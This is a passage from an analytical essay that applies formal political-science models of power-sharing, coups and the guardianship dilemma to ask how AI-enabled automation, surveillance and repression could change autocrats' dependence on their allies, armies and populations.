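Boix and Svolik weigh the two effects in the ruler's decision whether to keep his promise. The regime has 1 unit of benefits to distribute in a good year and nothing in a crisis, and good years come with probability π. The ruler promises each ally β units for every unit of power she holds, so his total bill in a good year is μβ. If he keeps that money, the allies consider any challenger's offer, and a rebellion succeeds with probability φ, which falls as ρ* rises. Let δ be the ruler's discount factor, a measure of his patience. He keeps his promise if

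δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + φ(π − μβ)].

Power-sharing survives more easily when the right-hand side is lower, because even an impatient ruler will then comply. The table gives its value for κ = 0.6, β = 1 and a crisis one year in five. With light punishment, r equals an ally's ordinary reward and offers are spread evenly between 0 and 2. With severe punishment, r is ten times that reward and offers range from −9 to 11, because the model requires some offers good enough to outweigh any punishment.

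| Ruler's share (λ) | Patience required, light punishment | Patience required, severe punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| just below 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 and above | no ruler is patient enough | no ruler is patient enough |

When punishment is light, a stronger ruler is more likely to keep his word, all the way up to the threshold, because what he saves by cheating shrinks faster than the threat does. When punishment is severe, this also holds at first, but the effect reverses as the ruler's strength nears 0.4, because hardly any offer can then persuade all of his allies to risk it.

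Boix and Svolik are not quite consistent on this point. In a footnote, they call the effect of the ruler's initial power ambiguous for this reason. In the main text, they conclude that a shift of power toward the ruler makes power-sharing harder, but they consider only the effect on the threat of rebellion. The footnote is more accurate for small shifts, but the main text is right about large ones because the threat disappears at λ = 1 − κ. In the light-punishment example, a rebellion against a ruler who cheats has about a 50 percent chance of success just below this threshold and no chance above it.

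If this model is roughly right, the allies of a ruler who is automating their work might notice no change in how he treats them, or even find him more reliable, until he passes a point after which they can do nothing. Good treatment today would therefore be poor evidence of good treatment later, and allies who understood this would have a reason to move against him before he reached that point. The two predictions about AI usually leave out this threshold, because they are stated as if the ruler's dependence on his allies declined smoothly.

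A ruler who cheats his allies while still below the threshold destabilizes his regime instead of securing personal rule. He breaks the agreement every year, and his allies stay only until a more attractive challenger appears. Boix and Svolik expect frequent changes of leader in such regimes. A ruler who overestimates how much AI has freed him from depending on allies could therefore end up weaker than if he had kept the agreement.

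### What councils and politburos add

The allies in this model have trouble telling a dishonest ruler from an unlucky one because only the ruler sees how much there is to distribute. If he announces a crisis and pays nothing, the allies cannot know whether oil revenue collapsed or he kept the money. To deter him from lying, they have to treat every announced crisis as a possible theft and consider rebelling.

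This makes the regime fragile even when the ruler is honest. In the light-punishment example at λ = 0.2, a crisis occurs one year in five, and the rebellion that follows succeeds three times in four. An honest ruler therefore has a 15 percent chance each year of being overthrown because his allies misread bad luck.

Both sides gain if the allies can check his figures. Boix and Svolik argue that politburos, governing councils and legislatures do this by bringing the ruler and his allies together regularly under agreed rules. Members can review spending and discuss major policies. A ruler who cancels meetings or changes the membership also gives them a warning that is much easier to read than a bad year's accounts. If the institution reveals the true figures completely, as Boix and Svolik assume for simplicity, the condition for keeping the promise becomes

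δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + πφ(1 − μβ)].

In the example, this lowers the required patience from 0.57 to 0.53. Its larger benefit is removing the 15 percent annual risk of a mistaken rebellion.

Both conditions contain φ, the chance that a rebellion succeeds. If φ is zero, each reduces to δ ≥ 1, which no ruler satisfies. A council can show its members that the ruler is stealing from them, but this does not help if they cannot remove him. Stalin's Politburo, for instance, kept its formal rules after the purges of the 1930s, but a small group he picked made the important decisions.

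Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, which empowers potential challengers and limits his discretion over power and resources. On this view, a council that merely receives reports constrains him little, but a rule that gives a rival control of the defence ministry can constrain him a great deal. In Boix and Svolik's model, the institution supplies information and the power to punish comes from elsewhere. For Meng, a good institution also supplies some of that power. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest judging a council by both the information its members receive and what they control.

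Allies can also have power outside the formal rules. The World (2022), a public-radio programme, describes research by Leber and colleagues on the "old guard" of an autocracy, established figures with long experience and their own patronage networks. The old guard can constrain a leader formally, through a body such as a guardian council, or informally, through the personal loyalty of subordinates, but often needs trust and coordination to do so. Leber and colleagues studied China's three leadership transitions after Mao, a highly personalist leader whose death was followed by a power-sharing arrangement that lasted more than three decades.

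Some allies have power because their subordinates are personally loyal to them, and automation could remove that power without anyone changing a rule. A retired general may still have influence because the colonels owe him their careers. If software takes over the colonels' work, he keeps his seat on the council, but the ruler has much less reason to listen to him. Nobody has tested this, but the change would be easy to miss because the council would look the same from outside.

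### What AI could change in these models

Neither model includes AI. The right-hand column of the table follows from Boix and Svolik's assumptions, while everything in the middle column is conjecture.

| Quantity | How AI could change it | Consequence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| λ, the ruler's own power | Raise it, if he controls systems that do his allies' work | He needs fewer allies, more of them must defect, and above 1 − κ none can replace him |
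| κ, the power needed to govern | Lower it, if any government could run the country with less help | He needs fewer allies, but a smaller share of them can remove him |
| r, the punishment for a failed rebellion | Raise it, if plotters become easier to identify afterwards | Allies need a better offer before they join |
| b and θ, what the ruler and a challenger offer | Raise both, if AI makes the state richer | Depends on which rises more |
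| π, the chance of a good year | Raise it, if AI makes revenue and administration steadier | Power-sharing is easier to keep up |
| What allies can see of the accounts | Improve or worsen it, depending on who gets access | Better information prevents mistaken rebellions, if the threat is credible |

The first two rows are easy to confuse, but they have opposite effects on the ruler's safety. Suppose AI lowers κ from 0.6 to 0.55 and leaves λ at 0.2. The ruler now needs only 0.35 from his allies instead of 0.4. But a challenger can also govern with less, and needs only 29 percent of the ruler's allies to defect instead of 50 percent. The λ at which the ruler becomes irreplaceable also rises from 0.4 to 0.45, so a ruler with a λ of 0.42, whom nobody could have replaced before, is now at risk. Cheap administrative AI that works for whoever is in power might well have this effect, so a smaller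 inner circle is weak evidence that a ruler is safer.

Profits from AI could also strengthen either the ruler or a challenger. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suggests that the AI booms in China and America could create a new class of elites who defer to the leader. Boix and Svolik's model allows this if the ruler decides who profits from the boom, because his allies' rewards then rise while a challenger can promise them little. If a challenger would control the same profits after taking office, he could offer more too, as in selectorate theory.

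Automation could also make the accounts easier or harder for allies to check. If council members each had their own access to an automated record of revenue and spending, they could check a ruler's claims much faster than if they depended on his finance minister. But a ruler who alone controlled the record could show each member a different, convincing version. Allies therefore have reason to demand access to the record before it becomes the only source of figures, while they can still make the ruler agree.

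The first row of the table also depends on an assumption that is more plausible when a ruler's power comes from generals and party bosses than when it comes from machines. In Boix and Svolik's model, a challenger cannot take the ruler's share of power. Power that comes from an AI system, however, might pass to whoever obtains the authorisation codes. Consider a ruler at λ = 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from a system that its operators could hand over to a challenger. The challenger could then assemble as much as 0.7, well above the 0.6 needed to govern. The ruler is irreplaceable in the model, but in practice this holds only as long as the operators stay loyal.

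## How the threat from the population shapes the bargain with elites

Boix and Svolik's model includes a ruler and his allies, but no population that could overthrow them both. In real autocracies both sides fear being overthrown, and this fear affects what allies will accept and whether a ruler wants them at all. It also creates the allies-versus-masses dilemma, in which measures that protect a ruler against his allies can expose him to the population, and vice versa. Before the Cuban Revolution, for example, Fulgencio Batista concentrated power in himself and a few officers. That left few people inside the government who could remove him, but it also gave the landowners and businesspeople he excluded less reason to defend his government.

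If AI systems can watch, censor and police a population, a ruler has less to fear from the people. He may well need his allies less as a result, but some of them would demand more from him.

### Why strong outsiders are supposed to favour power-sharing

In *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019), the political scientist Jack Paine describes a common view he calls the conventional threat logic. A ruler who brings a group into government gives it access to soldiers, money and offices that it can use against him, but excluded groups often rebel. Paine calculates that African ethnic groups with senior government posts have been 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. Between 1945 and 2010, autocracies that excluded ethnic groups making up at least a quarter of the population had armed conflict in 30 percent of years, compared with 15 percent for more inclusive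 autocracies. These are correlations, and some rulers probably excluded groups that were already close to rebellion.

On this view, a ruler accepts the risk of a coup only when he fears outsiders more than a coup. Stronger outsiders should therefore lead to more power-sharing, more coup attempts and more falls from power, and AI that weakened outsiders should reduce all three.

Paine argues that none of this follows automatically, because a group that could win a civil war can often win a coup too. Its strength is therefore a reason both to include it and to exclude it. In 1975 three armed movements shared power in Angola's transitional government. Two of them could clearly have fought a civil war if excluded, but the MPLA, which controlled the government, had no institutions that could make its promises credible or protect it from a coup. The arrangement had collapsed by August. In Benin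 and Ghana, where large ethnic groups lived close to the capital and a civil war would have been devastating, power-sharing lasted for decades despite many coups.

In these cases the excluded elite is itself the outside threat. AI repression would mostly affect the population at large, which Paine's model treats separately.

### What allies charge when the population is weak

In the model, the regime has revenue of 1. If the ruler includes an elite group in government, the group receives a guaranteed share h, and he can then offer it a further payment x. The most he can credibly offer may fall anywhere between 0 and 1 − h, and he learns this limit only after he has decided whether to share power. If he cannot offer enough, the elite attempts a coup, which succeeds with probability p. Fighting destroys a share c of the revenue.

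Afterwards the masses may take over. They succeed with probability m if the ruler and the elite have fought, but only v × m if the two have stayed united, so v measures how vulnerable a united regime is. Allies who stood by the ruler then get nothing. Allies who had just won a coup keep a fraction a of their winnings, so a measures how well they would do under mass rule. An included elite accepts the ruler's offer if

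(1 − v·m)(h + x) ≥ p[1 − m(1 − a)](1 − c).

The left side is the value of loyalty and the right side is the value of a coup. A threat from the masses reduces both, but it reduces the value of a coup more than the value of loyalty if a is below 1 − v, because such allies would lose a great deal if a coup let the masses take power. When the threat recedes, a coup becomes more attractive to these allies, and they ask the autocrat for more.

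The table uses p = 0.5, c = 0.2, h = 0.2 and v = 0.2. The model requires a guaranteed share too small to buy loyalty on its own, even from the weakest possible elite. A share of 0.2 is small enough if that elite's coup would succeed more than a quarter of the time. The model also requires that the ruler could sometimes buy off an excluded elite, which holds here for any rebellion that is not certain to succeed. The table gives the lowest x that allies would accept, and the chance that the ruler cannot offer it and faces a coup attempt.

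| Strength of the masses (m) | Price of allies who fear them (a = 0.1) | Chance of a coup attempt | Price of allies who would do well under them (a = 0.95) | Chance of a coup attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 6% | 0.23 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 14% | 0.22 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 18% | 0.21 | 27% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.20 | 25% |

If AI repression reduces m from 0.5 to 0, frightened allies demand more, up from 0.04 to 0.20, and the chance that they attempt a coup quadruples. Allies who would do well under the masses demand slightly less, down from 0.23 to 0.20, because they can no longer threaten to join the winning side. With these values, the effect reverses at a = 0.8, so all allies except those who would do best under the masses would demand more.

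Malaysia is Paine's main example of frightened allies. Communist insurgents attacked Chinese business leaders as well as Malays, and the business leaders' party, the MCA, allied with the main Malay party, UMNO. Their coalition governed until 2018. If a machine had removed the communist threat early on, the business leaders might have demanded better terms, though nobody can test this. Paine's example of an elite with good prospects under another government is the Egyptian army, which chose not to disperse the protesters in 2011.

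An AI system's effect on the bargain depends largely on whether it would keep protecting the government after a coup. If it would protect whoever won, it reduces m, and allies can attack the ruler with less fear of the crowd. If it works only while the army and the ministries cooperate, for instance by supplying data or approving its use, it reduces v and leaves m unchanged. In the example, cutting v from 0.2 to 0 lowers what the ruler must give the frightened allies from 0.04 to 0.02. A ruler who wants docile allies should therefore prefer a system that fails when the elite splits, although such a system also keeps him dependent on them. This is an inference from the model, which does not mention AI.

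The model assumes that the ruler cannot take back the guaranteed share, h, but nobody in an autocracy enforces that kind of promise. If the allies believe he can take h back at will, it is worth nothing to them. When the masses pose no threat, this belief raises the chance of a coup attempt from 25 to 40 percent.

### When the ruler prefers to exclude them

If the elite requires a large guaranteed share, the ruler can exclude it from power instead. He then keeps that share, and the elite can only rebel from outside, which is less likely to succeed than a coup. But he faces the masses without a united elite behind him, which raises the probability that they overthrow him from v × m to m.

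Suppose a rebellion by the excluded elite succeeds one time in five. The next table compares the ruler's expected income when he shares power with frightened allies and when he excludes them. The last column gives his chance of losing office, to the elite or to the masses, if he chooses the option that pays better.

| Strength of the masses (m) | Ruler's income if he shares power | Ruler's income if he excludes allies | Better choice | Chance of losing office |
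|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | Share | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.56 | Share | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.64 | Exclude | 23% |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Exclude | 4% |

The autocrat drops his allies once m falls below about 0.26. Until then, he meets their rising demands because he still needs a united regime. Allies who would do well under the masses lose their places sooner, at about m = 0.36, because they demand more to begin with. In this example, the conventional view is therefore right about who shares power, but it misses the period before the switch, when the frightened allies demand more and become more dangerous.

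The ruler's own safety does not improve steadily either. At the switching point, excluding his allies raises his chance of losing office from 14 to 29 percent, and the risk does not return to 14 percent until m has fallen to about 0.1. He accepts this because he keeps much more if he survives. Paine shows that this can happen generally in his model, because the dictator maximises expected income rather than time in office. A ruler who cared mainly about survival would keep his allies longer. But one who overestimated his new surveillance system might drop them too soon, and a population he believed was under control could then overthrow him.

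The model so far assumes that the ruler can exclude allies whenever he likes, but they may respond to a purge with a coup. Paine suggests including the probability that a purge fails, in which case the elite fights from inside the government. With no threat from the masses, the ruler in the example would share power only if a purge had more than about an 83 percent chance of failing. With m at 0.5 and frightened allies, he would share power even if a purge were certain to succeed. The threat from the masses thus protects the ruler's allies, though they may not realize this until the threat is gone.

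The opposite can happen with allies who would do very well under mass rule. In one of Paine's examples, an elite coup is certain to succeed, a is 0.8, and even a united regime is quite vulnerable (v is 0.7). The ruler shares power when the masses are weak, but excludes these allies when the masses are strong because no offer he can make would keep them loyal. By weakening the threat from the masses, AI repression would make this ruler more willing to share power.

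### Rulers who use the population against their allies

In Paine's model the ruler cannot choose how strong the masses are. James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland, in *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018), argue that some rulers make it easier for the population to mobilise in order to frighten their allies. Publishing economic data can do this, because citizens who see the same bad figures, and know that others have seen them, find it easier to protest together. Allies who plot a coup then have to fear that it will bring crowds onto the streets and destroy the whole regime.

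Suppose, for example, that the ruler takes 60 percent of the regime's income and his allies take 40 percent. Let q be the chance that the masses overthrow a united regime, and suppose that a coup doubles it. Loyal allies can expect 0.4(1 − q). If they stage a coup, which always succeeds in this model, they take the ruler's share and can expect 0.6(1 − 2q). The two are equal at q = 0.25, so the ruler must expose the regime to a 25 percent risk of revolution to keep his allies loyal. If a coup would triple the risk, a risk of about 14 percent is enough. Hollyer and colleagues conclude that rulers who are already hard to remove should disclose less, because they have less need to frighten their allies.

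If automated policing keeps q, the risk that the masses win, below ten percent whatever the ruler publishes, that risk no longer deters his allies from a coup. Even at ten percent, they can expect 0.36 from loyalty and 0.48 from a coup that doubles the risk. A ruler with sole power to switch off the policing might still deter them by threatening to let the crowds in if they moved against him. He would have to convince them that he would do it and that they could not seize the controls first. All of this is conjecture. It also assumes the extreme case, as Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland's model does, in which allies lose everything if the masses win.

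They measure disclosure by whether governments reported each of 240 economic and social statistics that the World Bank published between 1980 and 2010. A one-standard-deviation increase in disclosure is associated with a 35 to 40 percent lower risk that insiders will remove the ruler in a coup. For a new leader in a typical military regime or monarchy, the first-year risk is about 3.25 percent if disclosure is very low and 1.75 percent if it is very high. Rulers also disclose more in their first five years, when their allies are most dangerous, and personalist regimes disclose less than others.

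These results fit the theory, but they rest on only 36 or 37 coups. The 95 percent interval for the main estimate runs from a 3 percent to a 58 percent reduction in risk, and it includes zero in several models that allow the effect to vary with economic growth. Hollyer and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions from observational data, and they note that more competent rulers might both publish better statistics and suffer fewer coups. The tactic is also risky for rulers. In earlier work, they found that the same increase in disclosure goes with a 38 to 61 percent higher risk of democratisation.

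### What digital repression did before current AI

The best statistical evidence on whether AI can reduce the threat from the masses comes from older technology. Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), studied the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that combined population databases, identity checks at hotels and railway stations, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. In Xu's theory, a government that cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones buys off the moderates with public welfare, but once it can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper.

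The police completed the system at different times in different places, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences design. This compares the change in counties that had the system with the change over the same years in counties that did not. China has about 3,000 counties, and their governments set much of their own spending. In the places that finished the first phase by 2005, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 percent more than elsewhere. Another method, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

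For the second phase, which added the cameras, Xu counted 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Pilot counties made about 0.1 more political arrests a year than other counties, a large increase given that the average was 0.13. By 2017 the gap had closed, possibly because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because the remaining ones had learned to hide. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with the system, and these counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have. Xu found no clear effect on school enrolment or the number of welfare centres.

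The population therefore got less when the government could monitor it better. Selectorate theory predicts the same result when the coalition shrinks, but here the result does not require a change in the coalition. Local security agencies got more money, even excluding spending on the surveillance system itself, which the central government mostly paid for. Surveillance gave the police more work, so in this case the technology assisted the ruler's agents rather than replacing them. Xu suggests but does not test that preventive arrests make a regime less reliant on its armed forces and so reduce the risk of a military takeover.

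Frantz and colleagues looked for similar patterns across autocracies between 2001 and 2017, using an index of digital repression built from expert ratings of six practices, including social media censorship and internet shutdowns. A one-unit increase in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in the following year by four to six percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent. In Cambodia, their example, the government temporarily blocked Facebook during protests after the 2013 election, created a "Cyber War Team" in 2014 and gave itself wide powers over telecommunications in 2015. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, although the government also used ordinary force.

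The study also found that torture and political killings increased when digital repression did. The data suggest that software helped rulers choose whom to attack and did not replace violence. The people who carry out the violence therefore kept their value to the ruler. When a regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse did not change significantly. Regimes that used more digital repression collapsed somewhat less often than others, but this result disappeared under other statistical methods.

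Both studies are evidence only about the size of m in Paine's model. Their data end in 2017, so they probably underestimate how much a government could reduce protest now. Still, a reduction of a few percentage points in the chance of protest would leave m well above zero.

### Why the population may stay dangerous

More recent evidence also suggests that the threat from the population persists. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent while digital control has deepened. Online censorship did not prevent the protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022, which grew over months and ended in direct criticism of the central leadership. Carrozza and colleagues argue that surveillance makes protest riskier but does not resolve grievances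 such as unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water. They add that visible surveillance may reduce trust in the government, which could lead to more protest.

Their article is a commentary and gives no figures. As they acknowledge, a rising count of protests does not show how many surveillance prevented. Better recording could also explain part of the rise. But if the masses remain a threat in China, which has one of the most sophisticated surveillance systems ever built, rulers elsewhere should not expect m to reach zero soon. China's leaders also still rely on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations for control, so they need the loyalty of the people who do this work.

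Carrozza and colleagues think AI may matter more in countries that are still becoming autocratic, because these countries can buy some of what China took decades to build. The ruler of such a country is also more likely to have generals and party leaders who can still remove him. If they support him mainly because they fear the population, a moderately effective AI system puts him in the range where Paine's model predicts the most trouble. His allies ask for more as the threat of unrest falls, but the population is still too dangerous for him to do without them.

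## Armed force with fewer soldiers and officers

A ruler who fears the population needs people who will fight it, and in a serious crisis he usually turns to the army. On the conventional view of the guardianship dilemma, strong enemies make him less safe from his own army because they force him to build a stronger one. Automated weapons seem to remove this danger because they have no political ambitions, but the people who command and maintain them may want to take power. Research on why armies obey or betray rulers therefore still applies to those people.

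### Paying soldiers not to take over

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) treats soldiers as a group with its own interests, whereas many models treat the army as a tool of the rich. In the model, a rich elite would like to prevent democracy, because poorer citizens would gain public goods at its expense, but it needs an army to do so. The elite can let democracy come, which suits it best when inequality is low or the army would be ineffective. It can build an army and pay soldiers enough that they prefer their jobs to a coup (an efficiency wage). Or it can pay them less and risk a coup. In Guatemala and El Salvador, elites created armies to repress the poor, and in the 1950s these armies set up dictatorships of their own. Costa Rica demobilised its army in 1949 and has stayed democratic.

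A new democracy that inherits a strong army has a commitment problem. Soldiers expect it to cut the army as soon as it can, so they do not believe its promises of future pay, and what it can pay them today may not be enough to keep them loyal. A foreign enemy makes those promises more credible, because the democracy then needs its soldiers.

A ruler who plans to replace his soldiers with machines is in much the same position. Suppose a coup succeeds half the time and gives the soldiers the state's whole revenue of 1 every year, while failed plotters get nothing. Soldiers value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. If their jobs are secure, a wage of 0.5 keeps them loyal. If they expect a 5 percent chance each year that machines will replace them, they require about 0.73. Above 11 percent, even the state's entire revenue would not be enough. This calculation is much simpler than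 the original model, and it assumes that soldiers who took power would never automate their own jobs. A ruler who still needed human soldiers at the border could more credibly promise to keep them.

The model also assumes that the army has a monopoly on the means of violence, an assumption stated explicitly in the NBER's summary of *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*. An automated force under separate command would end this monopoly. If the force cut the chance of a successful coup to one in four, a wage of 0.25 would satisfy soldiers with secure jobs. But the people who run the automated force would be a second army, and the ruler would have to keep them loyal too.

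Acemoglu and colleagues find that natural resources, which soldiers can easily seize, make a democracy more vulnerable to coups. The effect on a regime run by the elite is ambiguous, because the resources provide money to pay soldiers but also make a coup more profitable. Highly automated industry might have similar effects if whoever held power could collect its income without much cooperation from workers.

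### Enemies that keep a general loyal

The conventional version of the dilemma leaves out what happens after a coup. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) point out in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. After soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré of Mali in 2012, for example, the state still faced the Tuareg rebellion.

In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. Let s be the strength of the general's army, which is his resources multiplied by his competence. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and an outside enemy, foreign or domestic, has a strength of T. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so the army beats the guards with probability s/(s + 1) and the enemy with probability s/(s + T). A loyal general who defeats the enemy keeps a position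 worth b, while one who has taken power gets 1. Defeat leaves him with nothing, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

b × s/(s + T) ≥ [s/(s + 1)] × [s/(s + T)] − c.

A stronger enemy reduces the value of both loyalty and power, but the cost of a coup stays the same, so a coup is no longer worthwhile if the enemy is strong enough. The table uses the values from McMahon and Slantchev's illustrations: b = 0.25, c = 0.3 and a general 16 times as competent as the ruler.

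| Enemy's strength (T) | Army the ruler would choose if loyalty were certain | Strongest army that stays loyal | Ruler's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50% |

The ruler can build the army he wants against an enemy of strength 4, but he has to keep it smaller than he would like against the weaker enemies. No coup happens in any of these cases, because a ruler who knows T can always find a size at which the army stays loyal.

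Coups happen in the model when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler builds an army of 4 because he expects an enemy of 4, but the general knows that the enemy is only 1. The general attempts a coup and succeeds four times in five. If the coup fails, the ruler has to lead the army against the enemy himself. He is a very poor commander in this example, so his overall chance of survival is about 4 percent. The opposite mistake is less dangerous. If the ruler prepares for an enemy of 1 and meets one of 4, his army stays loyal but wins only 35 percent of the time, instead of 50.

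McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups are less likely during wars and international crises. This fits their model, since a war makes it hard to disagree about whether the enemy is dangerous. They acknowledge other possible reasons, such as soldiers having fewer opportunities for a coup while fighting. The coup in Mali, however, happened during an active rebellion. The model can explain it only if the rebels were too weak to deter the soldiers or the president had misjudged them.

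The limit applies to the army's total strength, whether it comes from soldiers or automated weapons. If AI made the general twice as effective against an enemy of strength 1, the ruler would have to halve the general's resources to keep him loyal, so the army would be cheaper but no stronger.

This changes if the weapons are less useful in a coup than in a war. McMahon and Slantchev assume they are equally useful in both, but concede that submarines and fighter jets may be exceptions. Against an enemy of strength 1, the ruler could safely build the army of strength 3 that he wants if the general could turn no more than about 60 percent of it against him. Software that kept armed drones out of the capital might impose that limit. So might singular loyalty, which means that an AI system is built to obey one person or office above the law and other officials. Either would work only while the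 general could not change the software.

AI could also affect how much the ruler knows about the enemy. If he has direct access to the same sensors and analysis as his general, the two men are less likely to disagree, and the risk of a coup falls. If the army runs the system and decides what he sees, the army can exaggerate the threat to get more weapons.

### Letting the ruler fall

An army that does not want to fight for a ruler can stay in its barracks while a crowd or a rebel force overthrows him. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that competent armies endanger dictators mainly by standing aside in this way, rather than by overthrowing them. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler, even if it does not want to govern. Paine concludes that only radical movements, which threaten everyone in the regime's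 elite, make a competent army loyal. Dictators therefore put competence first only in narrow circumstances.

Paine disagrees with McMahon and Slantchev because a defeated general may keep his job in Paine's model but gets nothing in theirs. Adding this possibility to the example above can give the general a reason to stand aside. If he stays loyal against an enemy of strength 4, he has a 50 percent chance of keeping his position, so he does better by standing aside if the enemy would let him keep more than half of what he has now. Against an enemy of strength 1, he would have to keep more than about 69 percent. A stronger enemy thus makes a coup less attractive but standing aside more attractive, unless the enemy would destroy the army too. This assumes that the ruler is certain to fall if the general stands aside and that the enemy keeps its word.

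If machines could disperse crowds, a ruler would no longer have to worry about whether thousands of conscripts expected to survive his fall and keep their careers under the next government. He would still have to worry about the people who run the machines, and Paine's argument may apply particularly strongly to them. A new government would probably want to keep skilled operators and engineers, especially if they had refused to attack its supporters. Infantry officers who had already ordered massacres would have much more to fear from it. If this is right, automating repression could leave a ruler dependent on the people with the least reason to stay loyal when his government is about to fall.

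### The case that machines strengthen repression

In a 2016 post on the international-politics blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff argues that autonomous weapons give authoritarian rulers a strong incentive to repress. She expects the weapons to spread, through open sales or black markets, to states that cannot develop them, where autocrats would buy them mainly for domestic use. Human enforcers, she argues, are corruptible, jealous and fickle, so an autocrat has to reward them with money, status or goods. He would not have to reward a weapon linked to facial recognition and online tracking, or worry that it would turn against his policies.

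Roff uses the terms of selectorate theory but goes beyond it by suggesting that a ruler could use such weapons to intimidate members of his own winning coalition instead of paying them. A ruler who could do this would no longer have to outbid a challenger for their support. But he would first need another way to keep the weapons' operators loyal, because he could not easily threaten them with weapons that they operate themselves.

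She anticipates the objection that rulers need bureaucracies and that people eventually rise up. She answers that every past system of oppression relied on human beings, so history is a poor guide to one that does not. This is a fair reply to the claim that automated repression must fail, but it doesn't show that such repression would succeed. Her argument shows more firmly that rulers have an incentive to buy the weapons than that the weapons would work.

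An unsigned comment on Roff's post describes a less extreme version that seems more realistic. Riot-control robots might still need many remote operators, but these could be fewer than the police they replaced, and they would leave digital records of everything they did. They could also work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could supervise them all. On this account, automation can be useful to a ruler even if operators can still refuse orders, because their refusal can be much easier to detect and punish than that of soldiers who have rifles and are scattered across a city.

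Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served human interests partly because they depended on people, including as soldiers and police. Automating security work weakens this dependence even if nobody plans to seize power, since a government can replace people gradually for ordinary reasons such as cost and safety. They are mainly concerned with the population's loss of influence, but the same change could also weaken officers whose standing depends on how many soldiers they command.

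In the slide set *Democracy and Robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of repression. He argues that governments repress less when repression costs more than it brings in. Robotic police and AI surveillance lower the cost. Automation also reduces the value of ordinary people as workers and soldiers, so a government loses less by mistreating them. He makes an exception for knowledge work, which he thinks governments have to reward because they cannot get it by force. If he is right, the engineers who maintain an automated army would be among the hardest people for a ruler to coerce.

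In *Blood and robots* (2019), Gartzke argues that automation makes the use of force cheaper and therefore more frequent, but less decisive, because a country that risks only machines does not show that it is willing to suffer for its aims. Opponents who cannot win by destroying machines also have more reason to attack civilians, because wars put pressure on governments by hurting people.

If the first point also holds for repression, the elite would learn less from a crackdown by machines than from one by soldiers. Soldiers who obey an order to shoot show everyone that the army still supports the ruler, but when machines shoot, a wavering minister learns only that their operators have not refused, and he may remain unsure whether the generals would resist a coup. If the second point holds, rebels would look for operators, technicians and their families, and the ruler would have to protect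 these people as well as pay them. Both predictions extend Gartzke's argument about war, and nobody has tested them in an autocracy.

### Which military jobs leave someone able to refuse

Whether a ruler still needs his army's cooperation after automation depends on which military jobs machines take over. Soldiers fire weapons and guard buildings, but other people command them, supply them and repair their equipment. The table lists who could still refuse to cooperate if machines did most of each job. Its entries are conjecture and do not describe any existing army.

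| Job | Effect of a refusal | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Firing on protesters or rebels | Lets an uprising grow within hours | Operators who launch the machines or authorise attacks |
| Guarding the ruler and key buildings | Leaves him open to a coup | Whoever controls the list of people the system lets in |
| Commanding | Leaves the force idle or sends it against the ruler | The few officers with authority over the whole force |
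| Maintaining | Weakens the force over days or weeks | Technicians and software engineers |
| Supplying | Weakens the force over weeks or months | Arms makers, chip suppliers and foreign governments |

The effect of a strike by drone technicians depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a fleet loses 2 percent of its remaining machines each day that technicians refuse to work. After a week, about as long as the Romanian uprising of 1989 took to bring down Ceaușescu, it would have 87 percent of its machines. After three months it would have about 16 percent. The strike would therefore do little to protect a crowd in the first week of an uprising, but it could bring down a ruler who faced months of unrest. Technicians who could shut the fleet down remotely would have far more power than those who could only stop repairing it.

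Automation could also make coups easier to organise. If each person a plotter approaches has a 10 percent chance of informing the ruler, a plot that needs 20 officers has about a 12 percent chance of staying secret, compared with 73 percent for one that needs three. McMahon and Slantchev mention that very large and complex armies may be hard to use in a coup, which could help explain why the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean armies have largely stayed out of politics. High automation might remove this protection, because a few officers could direct most of the army's strength without persuading anyone else.

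In the model, easier plotting would lower the cost of attempting a coup, c. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the strongest army that stays loyal against an enemy of strength 1 falls from 2.2 to 1.4. The ruler can partly make up for this by improving the position of the remaining officers, b, and a small group is cheaper to reward generously. Raising b from 0.25 to 0.35 would bring the limit back up to 1.9.

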